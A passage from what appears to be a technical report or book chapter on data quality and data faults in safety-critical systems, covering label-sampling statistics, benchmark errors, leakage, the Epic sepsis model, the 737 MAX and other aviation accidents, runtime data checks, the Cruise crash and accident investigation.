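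Failure mode and effects analysis usually ranks problems by a risk priority number, the product of ratings for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection. On the common scale of 1 to 10, a fatal but rare failure might score 10 × 2 × 3 = 60, while a frequent nuisance scores 4 × 5 × 5 = 100 and gets attention first. The Club's matrix largely avoids this problem, since a failure that could kill several people never falls below DSAL 3. In 2019, American and German car industry bodies replaced the risk priority number in their joint handbook with tables that give severity more weight. Teams that use the machine learning version of the analysis would do well to review every potentially fatal failure, whatever its score.

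### What a random sample can establish

Nobody can recheck 200,000 labels by hand at reasonable cost, so the approver usually has to rely on a sample. Suppose a checker examines n labels chosen at random and finds no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting the chance at 5% gives the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample:

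(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If the checker finds no errors in a sample of 300, we can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. The upper limit rises to about 4.7 ÷ n with one error and 6.3 ÷ n with two, where n is the sample size.

An error rate of 1% would mean 2,000 wrong labels in the invented dataset, and they may not be spread evenly. Only 1,000 of the pedestrians, or 0.5%, are pushing bicycles. All 1,000 could be mislabeled without taking the overall error rate above 1%.

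A random sample is also poor at finding such a small group. A sample of 300 pedestrians has about a 78% chance (1 − 0.995³⁰⁰) of including at least one person pushing a bicycle. On average it includes 1.5 of them, which is too few to judge the group. A random sample would need about 60,000 pedestrians to include 300 of them. Drawing 300 from this group alone gives the same assurance about the group for a two-hundredth of the work, so each rare but dangerous class needs its own sample.

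A check that samples only existing labels misses people who have no label. Udacity's driving dataset lacked labels for hundreds of pedestrians, and a checker who examined only its labels could have found every label correct. To find missing labels, a second team has to mark people in the images without seeing the first team's work. The team can look for likely candidates in another source, such as laser scanner readings, though this search may miss people too.

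The formula assumes that the samples are independent and that the checker notices every error. Frames from one drive often share the same light, street and even person. If 300 frames come from only ten drives, and errors within a drive are strongly correlated (0.5), the frames provide about as much information as 19 independent ones. The upper limit then rises from 1% to roughly 15%. If the checker notices only 80% of errors, finding none in 300 independent frames gives a limit of 1.25%.

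### Recording the evidence

The 2026 edition of the Safety-Critical Systems Club's guidance requires verification reports, a justification for every requirement that the data does not fully meet, and a record of the remaining risks. The entry for people pushing bicycles might look like this.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | Missing or wrong labels on people pushing bicycles at night |
| Grade | DSAL 3, assuming that independent radar braking stays on |
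| Requirement | Error rate below 1%, with 95% confidence |
| Check | A second team marked 300 such people, each from a different drive, without seeing the existing labels |
| Result | One error; upper limit 1.6% |
| Not covered | Snow; unlit country roads |
| Decision | No approval for night driving; correct the labelling instructions, relabel, and check a new sample |

One error in 300 is a rate of only 0.33%. The data may be better than the requirement, but the sample is too small to establish this. With one error, the team would need a sample of about 475 to bring the upper limit down to 1%.

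The team should also decide the size of the sample before drawing it. If the true error rate is exactly 1%, a sample of 300 will contain no errors about one time in 20. A team that draws ten such samples from the same uncorrected data has about a 40% chance of getting at least one with no errors. The record should therefore list every sample, including those that failed.

### Errors in standard test sets

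After checking the data, developers usually offer a test score as evidence that the model works. The score depends on the labels in the test set, which may be wrong. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, examined ten test sets widely used to compare models of images, text and sound. They used trained models to find labels that looked implausible, and human reviewers confirmed that about half of these were wrong. The researchers estimated an average error rate of at least 3.3% across the test sets, and about 6% in ImageNet, a collection of photographs.

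Such errors can make the worse model look better. On ImageNet examples whose original labels were wrong, smaller models tended to agree with the corrected labels more often than larger ones did, possibly because the larger models had learned the labellers' mistakes. The researchers calculated that a small model would overtake a larger one if the proportion of these examples in the test set rose by 6%. These are general research datasets, and nobody has linked their errors to an accident.

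The problem has continued in newer tests. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema et al., 2024) estimated that 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a popular test for language models, contained an error. For a safety-related system, the test set needs stricter checks than the training data. A few wrong training labels may have little effect on a model, but a wrong test label can hide a dangerous error from the person who has to approve the model.

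### Leakage between training and test data

Leakage occurs when training gives a model information that it would not have in real use, which makes its test score too high. Suppose a dataset contains 20 frames of each pedestrian, and a developer randomly assigns 80% of the frames to the training set and the rest to the test set. Almost every pedestrian in the test set will then also appear in the training set, in nearly identical frames, so the model can score well by recognising a particular red coat. Assigning each drive entirely to one set prevents this, and assigning each city entirely to one set is a stricter test.

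Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, collected reviews from 17 scientific fields that had found leakage in a total of 294 papers. They distinguish eight types of leakage. Some involve duplicates, others an input that gives away the answer, and others a test set that doesn't represent the people or events of interest.

Kapoor and Narayanan also reanalysed studies that predicted civil wars. In four papers, complex models had apparently outperformed logistic regression, a much older statistical method. All four had leakage, and after Kapoor and Narayanan corrected it, the complex models did not perform meaningfully better than logistic regression. In one paper, the researchers had filled in missing values using the training and test data together, so the training data contained information about the test answers.

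The 294 papers cannot be used to estimate an error rate, because the reviews looked for errors only in selected groups of studies. By 2024 the list had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields, partly because more people were looking. That year, Kapoor, Narayanan and other researchers published REFORMS, a 32-question checklist for scientific studies that use machine learning. Several of the questions are about leakage.

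### Covid-19 imaging models

Researchers built hundreds of models in the early months of the pandemic to detect Covid-19 in chest X-rays and CT scans. In *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate for COVID-19 using chest radiographs and CT scans* (2021), Roberts, Driggs, Thorpe and colleagues searched for papers released between January and early October 2020. They found 2,212, kept 415 after an initial screening, and examined in detail the 62 that passed quality checks. They judged none of the models in those 62 papers fit for clinical use.

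Many of the problems came from the data. Some researchers had combined several public collections without realising that one contained images from another, so the same image could appear in both the training and test sets. Others took their Covid-19 images from adults and their comparison images from a collection of children aged one to five, so a model could separate the groups by recognising a child's chest. If the researchers had asked in a guideword meeting where each group of images came from, they would probably have discovered this within minutes.

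In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) confirmed the danger. Their models performed much worse on images from other hospitals and relied partly on irrelevant features such as text markers on the X-rays. Neither study reported harm to patients, since most of the models were never put into clinical use. In 2024 an international group published TRIPOD+AI, a 27-item checklist for reporting medical prediction models, which covers where researchers got their data and how they prepared it. Reporting these details makes bad data easier to spot but doesn't prevent its use.

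### The Epic sepsis model

The sepsis model that the University of Michigan's hospital switched off in April 2020 came from Epic, a large American supplier of hospital record systems. Hundreds of hospitals had installed it, though few independent evaluations were available. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested it on 38,455 stays at the Michigan hospital between December 2018 and October 2019.

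Sepsis developed in 2,552 of the stays. The model flagged 6,971 stays at the alert threshold the researchers used, but only 843 of these, about one in eight, involved sepsis. It missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases, 67% of the total. Its ranking score was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83 in its documents.

Epic replied that the researchers had used a hypothetical set-up, had not tuned the model as a hospital should before using it, and had chosen a low threshold suited to teams that want to flag many patients. Tuning could improve the balance between missed cases and false alarms, but the reply is weak on the main point, because the ranking score does not depend on the threshold and a higher threshold would have missed even more patients. The threshold was also within Epic's recommended range. A fairer criticism is that the study covered only one hospital system and did not measure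 whether patients came to harm.

In October 2022 the health news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled its sepsis model. The company adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins and advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients' data before using it. It also stopped using doctors' orders for antibiotics as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects sepsis, so this input could improve the model's measured performance without giving the doctor any new information.

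*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran et al., 2024) measured how much such timing matters for the original model, using about 77,000 hospital stays in Michigan. With predictions from the whole stay included, the model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 87% of the time. This fell to 62% using only predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% using only those made before the first order for a blood culture, a test that doctors request when they suspect infection. An approver should therefore ask what staff already knew when the model made each prediction in the test.

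### Standards and law

Standards now cover most of these points, but they generally list what organisations should consider rather than specify how good the data must be. In December 2024 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/PAS 8800, on the safety of artificial intelligence in road vehicles. It sets out a life cycle for datasets, in which developers derive data requirements from the vehicle's safety requirements, analyse how faults in the dataset could cause unsafe behaviour, check the data against the requirements, and maintain it after release. The document is a publicly available specification, a provisional form that ISO must later revise, convert into a full standard or withdraw. Schmitt and colleagues complain that this document and related standards require rigour without prescribing specific techniques, and their own method is meant to fill that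 gap.

The ISO/IEC 5259 series covers data quality for machine learning in any industry. Its first five parts appeared in 2024 and 2025 and deal with terms, quality measures, management requirements, processes and governance. An organisation can use the measures to define "complete" or "balanced", but has to choose its own limits. This series and ISO/PAS 8800 are voluntary unless a contract or regulator requires them.

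Aviation has long graded navigation data by the harm an error could do. Runway thresholds belong to the most critical class, and international rules call for their coordinates to a hundredth of a second of arc. Nepal's aviation authority published the coordinates of the planned threshold at Kathmandu in whole seconds, which is much less precise. For machine learning, EASA asks developers in its 2024 guidance to show that their data covers the conditions in which the system will operate, and to keep the test data independent of the training data. EASA published a formal proposal based on this work in November 2025, and public consultation on it ran until February 2026.

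Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of systems the Act classes as high-risk to document where their data came from, how they labelled and cleaned it, and what they assumed it to measure. They must also look for biases and gaps. The data has to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and complete for its purpose. The Act sets no maximum error rate, so a sample like the one in the worked record could be evidence but would not determine whether the data complies.

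These duties were to begin in August 2026. The EU postponed them, mainly because the technical standards that would explain how to comply were late. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now begin on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

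Even then, Article 10 will not apply directly to a pedestrian detector in a car. The Act leaves cars and aircraft under their own safety laws, and the EU is meant to take the Act's requirements into account when it next writes detailed rules under those laws. A car manufacturer could therefore wait a long time for rules that reflect Article 10, and has more reason to start with ISO/PAS 8800.

### Whether such processes prevent accidents

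One fair objection is that nobody has shown that organisations with a data safety process have fewer accidents. Graydon and Holloway (2015) make a similar criticism of standards for safety-critical software in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, a NASA report. They argue that relying on a standard without knowing whether it works is an experiment, and an unplanned one if nobody collects the results. The data errors in the Mars Climate Orbiter and Cambrian line cases occurred despite a written specification and a written procedure, respectively.

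One reply is that accidents are too rare to settle the question. Suppose a process halves the accident rate, and researchers compare two equally busy groups of organisations, one with the process and one without. They would need to observe about 70 accidents to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The Club's whole collection has 38 entries, from many industries. The lack of proof is therefore to be expected whether the process works well or does nothing.

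Surgery has enough patients for a better test of checklists, and the results are mixed. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes, Weiser, Berry and colleagues, 2009) found that the death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8% after eight hospitals introduced a checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan, Saskin and colleagues, 2014) found that when 101 hospitals adopted checklists, the death rate fell only from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could be due to chance. This may be because the Ontario hospitals ticked the boxes without changing how they worked. A data safety process could fail in the same way if the approver merely collects signatures.

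An organisation can measure how well its review process finds errors. Before a review, somebody outside the team plants 100 known errors in a copy of the dataset. If the reviewers find 80 of them and 40 real errors, they are catching about 80%, which suggests that the dataset had around 50 real errors and about ten remain. This estimate is too optimistic if the planted errors are easier to spot than the real ones, so the planted errors should imitate those that earlier reviews missed.

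## Detecting bad data while the system runs

Checks before release can't catch a sensor that fails later or a message that arrives damaged, so a safety-related system also has to check its data while running. The table shows five things it can do, using an aircraft's altitude reading as an example.

| Choice | Example | What has to follow |
|---|---|---|
| Compare sources | Two altimeters differ by 2,000 feet | A rule for which to believe, or a way to fly without either |
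| Test plausibility | The reading drops 10,000 feet in one second | A decision on how long to use the previous value |
| Warn | An alarm tells the pilots that the reading is doubtful | Pilots who have the time, training and information to respond |
| Reject | The autopilot ignores the reading | A message to everything else that uses it |
| Fall back | The autopilot hands control to the pilots | A way of flying that doesn't depend on the same reading |

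The last column is easy to neglect. In its advice on moving data between systems, the Safety-Critical Systems Club asks what a program should do when it can't accept some of the data. The program may stop, reject the data and tell somebody, reject it silently, or substitute something else. A running system has the same options but less time to choose. Suppose a car rejects a faulty speed reading and keeps using the last good one while braking at 7 metres per second squared. The old value is 0.7 metres per second too high after a tenth of a second, and 14 metres per second too high after two seconds.

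A system can also reject data that is correct. In 2013 a C-130 Hercules transport aircraft landed at Bar Yehuda, an airfield 1,210 feet below sea level beside the Dead Sea. According to the Club, the navigation system stopped responding because its designers had not allowed for altitudes more than 400 feet below sea level. People can make the same mistake, as happened at Advocate Lutheran Hospital, where the infant who died had received more than 60 times the sodium chloride his doctors ordered. A blood test showed abnormally high sodium, but a laboratory technician assumed the reading was inaccurate. An extreme result may come from a faulty test or from a patient in danger, so the laboratory should repeat the test and alert the doctor without waiting for the new result.

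### The Boeing 737 MAX

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing all 157. Both aircraft were Boeing 737 MAX 8s. The main source for the Lion Air accident is the 2019 final report by Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee (KNKT).

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted higher and farther forward. They tend to push the nose up when the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, is already high. To counter this, Boeing added software called MCAS, which lowered the nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

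On the Lion Air aircraft, the left sensor read about 21 degrees too high. A workshop had miscalibrated it during a repair, and mechanics fitted it the day before the accident. KNKT could not establish that they had tested it properly afterwards. The Safety-Critical Systems Club adds that 31 pages were missing from the maintenance log, including the records of that test.

Each time MCAS activated, it could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees over about nine seconds. The pilots could stop it by countering with their trim switches, but it started again five seconds after they released the switches if the reading was still too high. Limiting each command therefore did not limit the total movement. If every activation moves the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees and the pilots reverse only 2, it will be 2.5 degrees out of position after five activations. The Lion Air crew countered MCAS more than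 20 times before they lost control.

Comparing the two sensors would have exposed the fault, because the right one was working. A plausibility limit would have been less reliable, because at a true angle of 5 degrees the faulty sensor would show 26, which is high but possible in a stalling aircraft. A simple limit could have caught the fault on the Ethiopian aircraft, where the left reading jumped to about 75 degrees while the right one showed about 15.

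The MAX could alert pilots when its sensors disagreed, but the alert worked only on aircraft whose airline had bought an optional display, which Lion Air had not. The crew of the aircraft's previous flight had the same trouble and landed safely after switching off the electric stabiliser controls, but they did not report all the symptoms. KNKT concluded that, without the alert, both the pilots and the mechanics lacked a clue to the faulty sensor.

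The wrong reading was the data failure, and neither accident would have happened in the same way without it. But airliner sensors fail from time to time, and designers have to expect it. Letting MCAS repeatedly move the stabiliser based on one sensor was a design failure, and so was leaving MCAS out of the pilots' manuals.

The certification failure concerned how Boeing and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) judged that design. Boeing first gave MCAS authority to move the stabiliser by 0.6 degrees, then raised this to 2.5 degrees during flight testing so that MCAS would also work at low speed. According to the Club, Boeing made this change without a new safety assessment. The US transport department's inspector general reported in 2020 that Boeing had not sent the FAA any certification documents detailing the change. Some of the FAA's flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification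 engineers did not.

Boeing had also assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct an unwanted movement of the stabiliser. Its simulator tests reproduced the movement but not the false reading that caused it. That reading also set off a vibrating control column and warnings about speed and altitude. The miscalibrated sensor was only one of nine contributory factors listed by KNKT, so attributing the accidents to "bad data" would leave out most of what had to change.

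The revised MCAS compares both angle-of-attack sensors and stays off if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more with the flaps up. It also activates only once each time the angle rises too high, and the pilots can always overcome it with the control column. Comparing two sensors doesn't reveal which one is wrong, so the system has to disable MCAS when they disagree. This is acceptable only because pilots can fly the MAX safely without it.

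### Outvoting a bad sensor

With three sensors, a computer can use the middle value. If the sensors read 5, 6 and 26 degrees, it uses 6 and ignores the faulty 26. Airbus aircraft have three angle-of-attack sensors, but two accidents in 2008 showed weaknesses in how the aircraft's computers used the readings.

On Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330 cruising over the Indian Ocean, a faulty unit labelled altitude data as angle of attack. The Safety-Critical Systems Club quotes an explanation in which the binary pattern for 37,012 feet became an angle of 50.625 degrees. When the flight computers detected such a spike, they used a remembered value for 1.2 seconds. If another spike was present when the 1.2 seconds ended, they could accept it as real. On this flight they did, and they pitched the nose down, injuring more than 100 people. The defence worked well against single spikes, but its designers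 had not anticipated several spikes 1.2 seconds apart.

In November 2008 an Airbus A320 crashed off Perpignan in France, killing all seven people aboard. French investigators found that water from washing the aircraft had frozen inside two of its three angle-of-attack sensors and fixed them at nearly the same angle. The computers rejected the third sensor, the only one working, because it disagreed with the other two. The frozen sensors had disabled the aircraft's low-speed protection, which the crew were checking at a low height.

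Majority voting protects against faults that affect sensors independently. It gives the wrong answer when a shared cause, such as water, ice or one maintenance error, affects most of them in the same way. The Club suggests using different technologies for critical measurements, or at least sensors from different manufacturers. Different technologies protect better, because sensors of the same type can freeze at the same time even if they come from different manufacturers.

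### The silenced warning at Guam

On 6 August 1997, Korean Air flight 801 hit Nimitz Hill, about three miles from the airport on Guam, killing 228 of the 254 people on board. Air traffic controllers there had a system that compared each aircraft's altitude with a map of safe altitudes and sounded an alarm if the aircraft was too low. The system should have covered everything within 55 nautical miles.

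The system had produced many false alarms. To reduce them, the FAA installed new software in February 1995 that suppressed every warning within 54 nautical miles, and an update in 1996 kept the setting. Warnings remained active only in a one-nautical-mile-wide ring over the open sea, which made up 3.6% of the original area (1 − 54² ÷ 55²).

The NTSB calculated that without the suppression the alarm would have sounded about 64 seconds before the crash, early enough for a controller to warn the crew. It found that the probable cause was the captain's poor briefing and flying of the approach, and his colleagues' failure to challenge him. It listed the suppressed warning as a contributing factor, along with the captain's fatigue and inadequate training.

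The fault was in a setting that controlled where the system used the terrain data, so the controllers would have heard no warning even if the data had been perfect. The Safety-Critical Systems Club lists the fidelity of the terrain database among the properties lost, but its account describes no error in the database.

The Club compares nuisance alarms to a kitchen smoke detector that goes off whenever somebody uses the toaster, until the owner takes out the battery. The FAA had good reason to reduce false alarms, since controllers who hear them all day learn to ignore them. It would have been safer to suppress warnings only at the places that caused the false ones, then check that the alarm still sounded for a simulated aircraft descending towards Nimitz Hill.

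### Contradictory instructions at Überlingen

A warning that reaches the crew can still fail if another warning contradicts it. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Bashkirian Airlines passenger jet and a DHL cargo jet collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board.

Both aircraft carried a collision avoidance system called TCAS. When two aircraft get too close, their TCAS units issue coordinated instructions for one crew to climb and the other to descend. Less than a minute before the collision, the controller in Zurich noticed the danger and told the passenger jet's crew to descend. Seconds later, their TCAS instructed them to climb, while the cargo jet's TCAS instructed its crew to descend. The passenger crew kept following the controller, so both aircraft descended.

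The avoidance method works only if both crews follow instructions from the same source. If one aircraft climbs and the other descends, each at 1,500 feet a minute, their vertical separation grows by 1,500 feet in 30 seconds. If both descend at that rate, it does not change. Either the controller's instruction or the two TCAS instructions would probably have worked alone.

The controller did not know what instructions TCAS had given the crews. He was working two stations alone, which was against the rules but had become accepted practice. Maintenance had left him with a slower backup radar, and he did not know that a visual collision warning was switched off. German investigators also found that the international rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. In January 2001, two Japanese airliners had narrowly missed each other after a similar conflict between instructions from a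 controller and from TCAS.

The TCAS data at Überlingen were correct, but the crew of the passenger jet had no unambiguous rule for choosing between TCAS and the controller. After the collision, the International Civil Aviation Organization made it clear that pilots must follow TCAS when the two conflict. Designers have to write such a rule in advance because a crew has no time to debate it.

### The flight plan that stopped two computers

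On 28 August 2023, a flight plan shut down the automatic flight-planning system of NATS, the company that controls most air traffic over the United Kingdom. The flight was from Los Angeles to Paris, and its route included two waypoints with the code DVL, Devil's Lake in North Dakota and Deauville in northern France. Both names were valid, and the plan followed the rules.

According to NATS's preliminary report, the software had to extract the part of the route that crossed UK airspace, so it identified where the aircraft would enter and leave. The exit point did not appear in the airline's original version of the plan, so the software looked for the next point after it that did. It eventually searched for DVL, meaning Deauville, and found Devil's Lake, which has the same code and was near the start of the route. This result implied that the aircraft would leave the UK before entering it.

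The program could not resolve the contradiction and shut itself down to avoid passing wrong data to controllers. The backup took over, received the same plan and shut down too, within 20 seconds of when the plan first arrived. Staff then had to enter flight plans by hand, at about 60 an hour compared with up to 800 automatically. NATS restricted traffic to a level controllers could handle safely. The disruption affected more than 700,000 passengers, but nobody reported an injury.

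Refusing to guess was sound, since a wrong route on a controller's screen could contribute to a collision. But the system stopped processing every plan, when it could have set that one aside, told a member of staff which plan it was, and continued with the others. This requires a program that can fail on one item without losing track of the rest, and designers may reasonably fear that an unexplained error has damaged other data too. One compromise is to quarantine the suspect plan and restart the program. If it then handles the next plans correctly, it can keep going, and if it fails again, the problem lies elsewhere.

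### Why an identical backup doesn't help

Backups work well against faults that occur at random. If each of two computers has a one in 1,000 chance of a hardware failure during a flight, and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is one in a million. But suppose one flight in 1,000 produces an input the software can't handle. If both computers run the same software and receive the same input, both will fail on that flight, so the chance of losing both is still one in 1,000. Ariane 5's main and backup units both failed for this reason.

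Having three copies of the equipment does not protect against such a fault. When a China Airlines Airbus A330 touched down in Taipei on 14 June 2020, all three of its primary flight computers stopped working. The Safety-Critical Systems Club reports that the aircraft lost its thrust reversers, automatic brakes and ground spoilers, the panels that help to slow it down, and that the pilots had to brake manually. It stopped about ten metres from the end of the runway. Taiwanese investigators found that a check on the rudder commands, meant to catch a faulty computer, had tripped in all three at almost the same time and shut them down, although none was faulty.

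Having different teams write the main and backup software helps, but less than multiplying their failure rates suggests. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 people separately write the same program and ran each version on a million test cases. The programs failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because different programmers had trouble with the same difficult inputs. A backup that does a simpler job is often better. NATS could have used one that only stored incoming plans and displayed them for staff, without trying to work out the UK part of the route.

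### Noise that looks like a message

The bad data in the cases so far had a definite source, but electrical noise can also produce data that nobody sent. This can happen on a data bus, a shared line that carries messages between the parts of a machine and can pick up noise. The Safety-Critical Systems Club warns that a system may accept such data as valid if it is believable.

Each message on the bus ends with a 16-bit checksum, which the receiver recalculates. There are 65,536 possible values, so a random message has one chance in 65,536 of carrying the right one. That sounds like ample protection. But if noise produces 200,000 random messages a second, the number that pass is:

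200,000 ÷ 65,536 ≈ 3.05 a second

A brake controller on such a line would receive about three false commands every second, each with a valid checksum. A 32-bit checksum has about 4.3 billion possible values and would reduce the rate to one every six hours, which is still poor for a machine that runs all day. This example is severe, since most noise changes only a few bits of a real message, and well-designed checks catch nearly all such changes.

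A longer checksum doesn't help with some other faults. *Functionally safe J1939 communication*, by Breitkreutz, lists several from an international standard, including messages that arrive twice or in the wrong order. A device may resend an old message because its software failed to clear the queue. The checksum will be correct because the message is intact. Numbering every message in sequence lets the receiver spot repeats and gaps.

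Rejected messages are also evidence that the whole line is unreliable. In the example, the receiver discards about 65,535 false messages for each one that gets through. OPC Foundation's *Probabilistic considerations*, part of a standard for communication between industrial machines, applies this idea. A receiver discards any message with a detected error, and the safety function becomes practically unusable if errors occur more than once in 6, 60 or 600 minutes, depending on the level of safety required. The noisy bus would exceed even the most lenient limit almost immediately. A press or a robot arm can usually stop safely when this happens, but a car must still be able to brake, so it needs a second line or a mechanical connection.

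### Detecting inputs that a model has not learned

A checksum can show that an image arrived intact, but not that a machine learning model will interpret it correctly. The National Academies recommend that each machine learning component have its own novelty detector, which raises an alarm if an input is too unfamiliar to process reliably. They also recommend a separate detector to check whether the system is operating in the conditions it was designed for, such as daylight and dry roads.

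One common method uses the model's confidence. If the threshold is 0.8 and the model scores an object 0.55 for "car" and 0.45 for "lorry", the detector flags it. Another method represents each image's features as a list of numbers, taken from inside the model, and measures how far a new image is from the training images. If the training images of pedestrians lie within three units of their average and a new image lies nine units from that average, the detector flags it.

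Both methods can miss objects that a person would easily recognize as unusual. The National Academies explain that models learn only the features they need for their task. A model that distinguishes pedestrians from cars, for example, may need only height and width. A kangaroo standing upright has roughly the height and width of a person, so its measurements fall within the range for pedestrians and neither method raises an alarm. More varied training data makes such gaps less likely, but there is no guarantee that it covers every way a future object might differ.

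Li and colleagues (2025) go further in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, arguing that low confidence shows only that the model finds it hard to choose between the classes it knows, which can happen even with an ordinary image. Conversely, a model trained on cats and dogs may confidently call an aeroplane a cat if the picture contains a feature that separates cats from dogs. They found that larger models and more data did not remove the problem. Their criticism applies to detectors built from a standard classifier, which are popular because they need little extra work.

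Results depend heavily on how difficult the test is. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, a 2023 comparison by Zhang and colleagues, one of the stronger methods rated an unfamiliar photograph as stranger than a familiar one about 96% of the time when the two kinds were very different, but only about 78% of the time when they were similar. Guessing would give 50%. The National Academies point out that any such estimate assumes the unfamiliar examples in the test resemble those the system will encounter later, and nobody can check this before the system is in use. A published miss rate is therefore only a rough guide to performance on the road or in a hospital.

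False alarms are also a serious problem because unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose a car's camera takes ten images a second, or 36,000 an hour, and 20 of them show something unfamiliar. A detector that catches 95% of unfamiliar images and wrongly flags 1% of familiar ones will raise 19 correct alarms and about 360 false ones. A car that braked hard each time would endanger the traffic behind it. Uber's engineers had this worry when they programmed the car involved in the Tempe crash to wait a second before braking. Raising the detector's alarm threshold reduces false alarms but makes it miss more unfamiliar images.

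The trade-off is less severe if a doubtful image leads to a mild response. The National Academies give the example of a car that cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead. It should slow down and move closer, and at night it could turn up its headlights. A car travelling at 20 metres a second that needs one second to react and can brake at 7 metres per second squared needs about 49 metres to stop. Slowing to 10 metres a second reduces this to about 17 metres and gives the camera more time to identify the object as the car gets closer. If the object turns out to be a plastic bag, the false alarm has delayed the car by a few seconds.

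To choose the right response, the system needs a measure of how reliable its estimates are. The National Academies ask for calibrated probabilities: if the model gives a 99% chance that a pedestrian will stay on the pavement, pedestrians should stay there in 99 out of 100 such cases. Developers can check calibration on recorded data, but the probabilities may no longer be calibrated when conditions change.

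### The Cruise accident

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman who was crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but ran over her and stopped. It then drove about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles an hour with the woman trapped underneath. She survived with serious injuries.

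Cruise commissioned an inquiry by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. According to their report, published in January 2024, the car detected the collision but wrongly classified it as a side impact. The software was designed to pull over out of traffic after a side impact, which is reasonable after a minor scrape. The woman's legs remained visible to one of the cameras, but the system did not track her after the impact.

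The other driver set off the first impact, and the Cruise car had very little time to react. But the dragging began after the car had stopped, when it could have stayed where it was without knowing exactly what had happened. The dragging resulted from a wrong classification and a design that let a single classification decide whether the car moved.

Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles in November 2023 and changed it so that a car would stay stationary after this kind of collision. The company estimated that, without the change, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might occur once in 10 million to 100 million miles. Such a rare event might never appear in ordinary road tests, but engineers could have found it by asking what would happen if the software mistook each type of collision for another.

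Pulling over is a fallback, but to do it safely the car needs good information about what is around and underneath it. That information is least reliable straight after a collision, because the impact may have damaged sensors or put somebody out of their view. Staying still requires much less information, but it is dangerous on a level crossing or a fast road. The car could stay where it is by default, call a human operator, and move only if the operator can confirm from the cameras that nobody is underneath, or if staying is clearly more dangerous. If the cameras do not show the space under the car, the operator should send somebody to look.

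## Investigating an accident when data is suspected

After an accident, investigators need to know what data the system held at the time. That is hard to establish once people have restarted, repaired or updated the system. A sound procedure has four steps:

1. Copy the data, logs, settings and software as they stood, before anyone tries to fix them.
2. Reconstruct the data's lineage, meaning where it came from and every change made to it.
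3. Find where the error entered, and each later point at which somebody could have caught it.
4. Test whether correct data would have changed the outcome.

The copying has to come first because nobody can do it later. It is also the step staff are most likely to skip, because they are under pressure to get the service running again.

### Lost logs on the Cambrian line

When speed restrictions disappeared from the Cambrian line's signalling computer in October 2017, staff focused first on restoring them. According to RAIB, a technician reset the computer at about 10:11 and kept trying other resets until 11:51, when he called the supplier. The supplier's engineer eventually advised him to delete information from the database of GEST, the system that should have supplied the restrictions. Normal service resumed at 15:50. By then the suspect database contents were gone, and new entries had overwritten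 the GEST event log.

Staff had to clear the database, but they could have copied it first. Neither Network Rail nor the supplier had told them what to save, so they relied on experience. They saved a log from a separate maintenance system but not the GEST records, because those had never been useful before. Experience with routine faults is a poor guide to what to save after a rare failure, because the evidence may be in records that nobody normally reads.

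The loss made the investigation much more laborious. The supplier built a replica of the system in France and had to work out from the code how GEST operated, because little of the original design information could be found. Tests showed that a corrupt database would cause the same failure. But RAIB could not rule out electrical interference, a power fault or a timing problem, so it called the corrupt database only "probable". It recommended a process for capturing the data needed to understand such failures. In a letter to RAIB, the rail regulator ORR (2021) recorded the recommendation as implemented.

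Investigators can still learn much from the records that survive. *Investigating Software Failures* (Brown, 2021), a talk by an RAIB inspector, compares the logs from each part of the signalling system. GEST's records showed the restrictions as loaded, but the maintenance log showed none in the signalling computer, and the train's log showed that none had arrived. The comparison places the fault between GEST and the signalling computer.

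Brown also sets out how to test a suspected cause. The cause must require only conditions consistent with the logs, produce what users saw at the time, and leave the same traces in the records. Engineers can freeze part of a program in a laboratory to see what happens, but they then have to identify something that could have frozen it in normal operation. More than one cause may pass every test, and the fewer records there are, the more explanations will fit.

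### Navigator Scorpio

Evidence can also be falsified. On 3 January 2014 the gas carrier Navigator Scorpio ran aground on Haisborough Sand in the North Sea. Nobody was hurt, and the ship floated free two and a half hours later. The main source is the Marine Accident Investigation Branch's *Grounding of the liquefied gas carrier Navigator Scorpio on Haisborough Sand* (2014).

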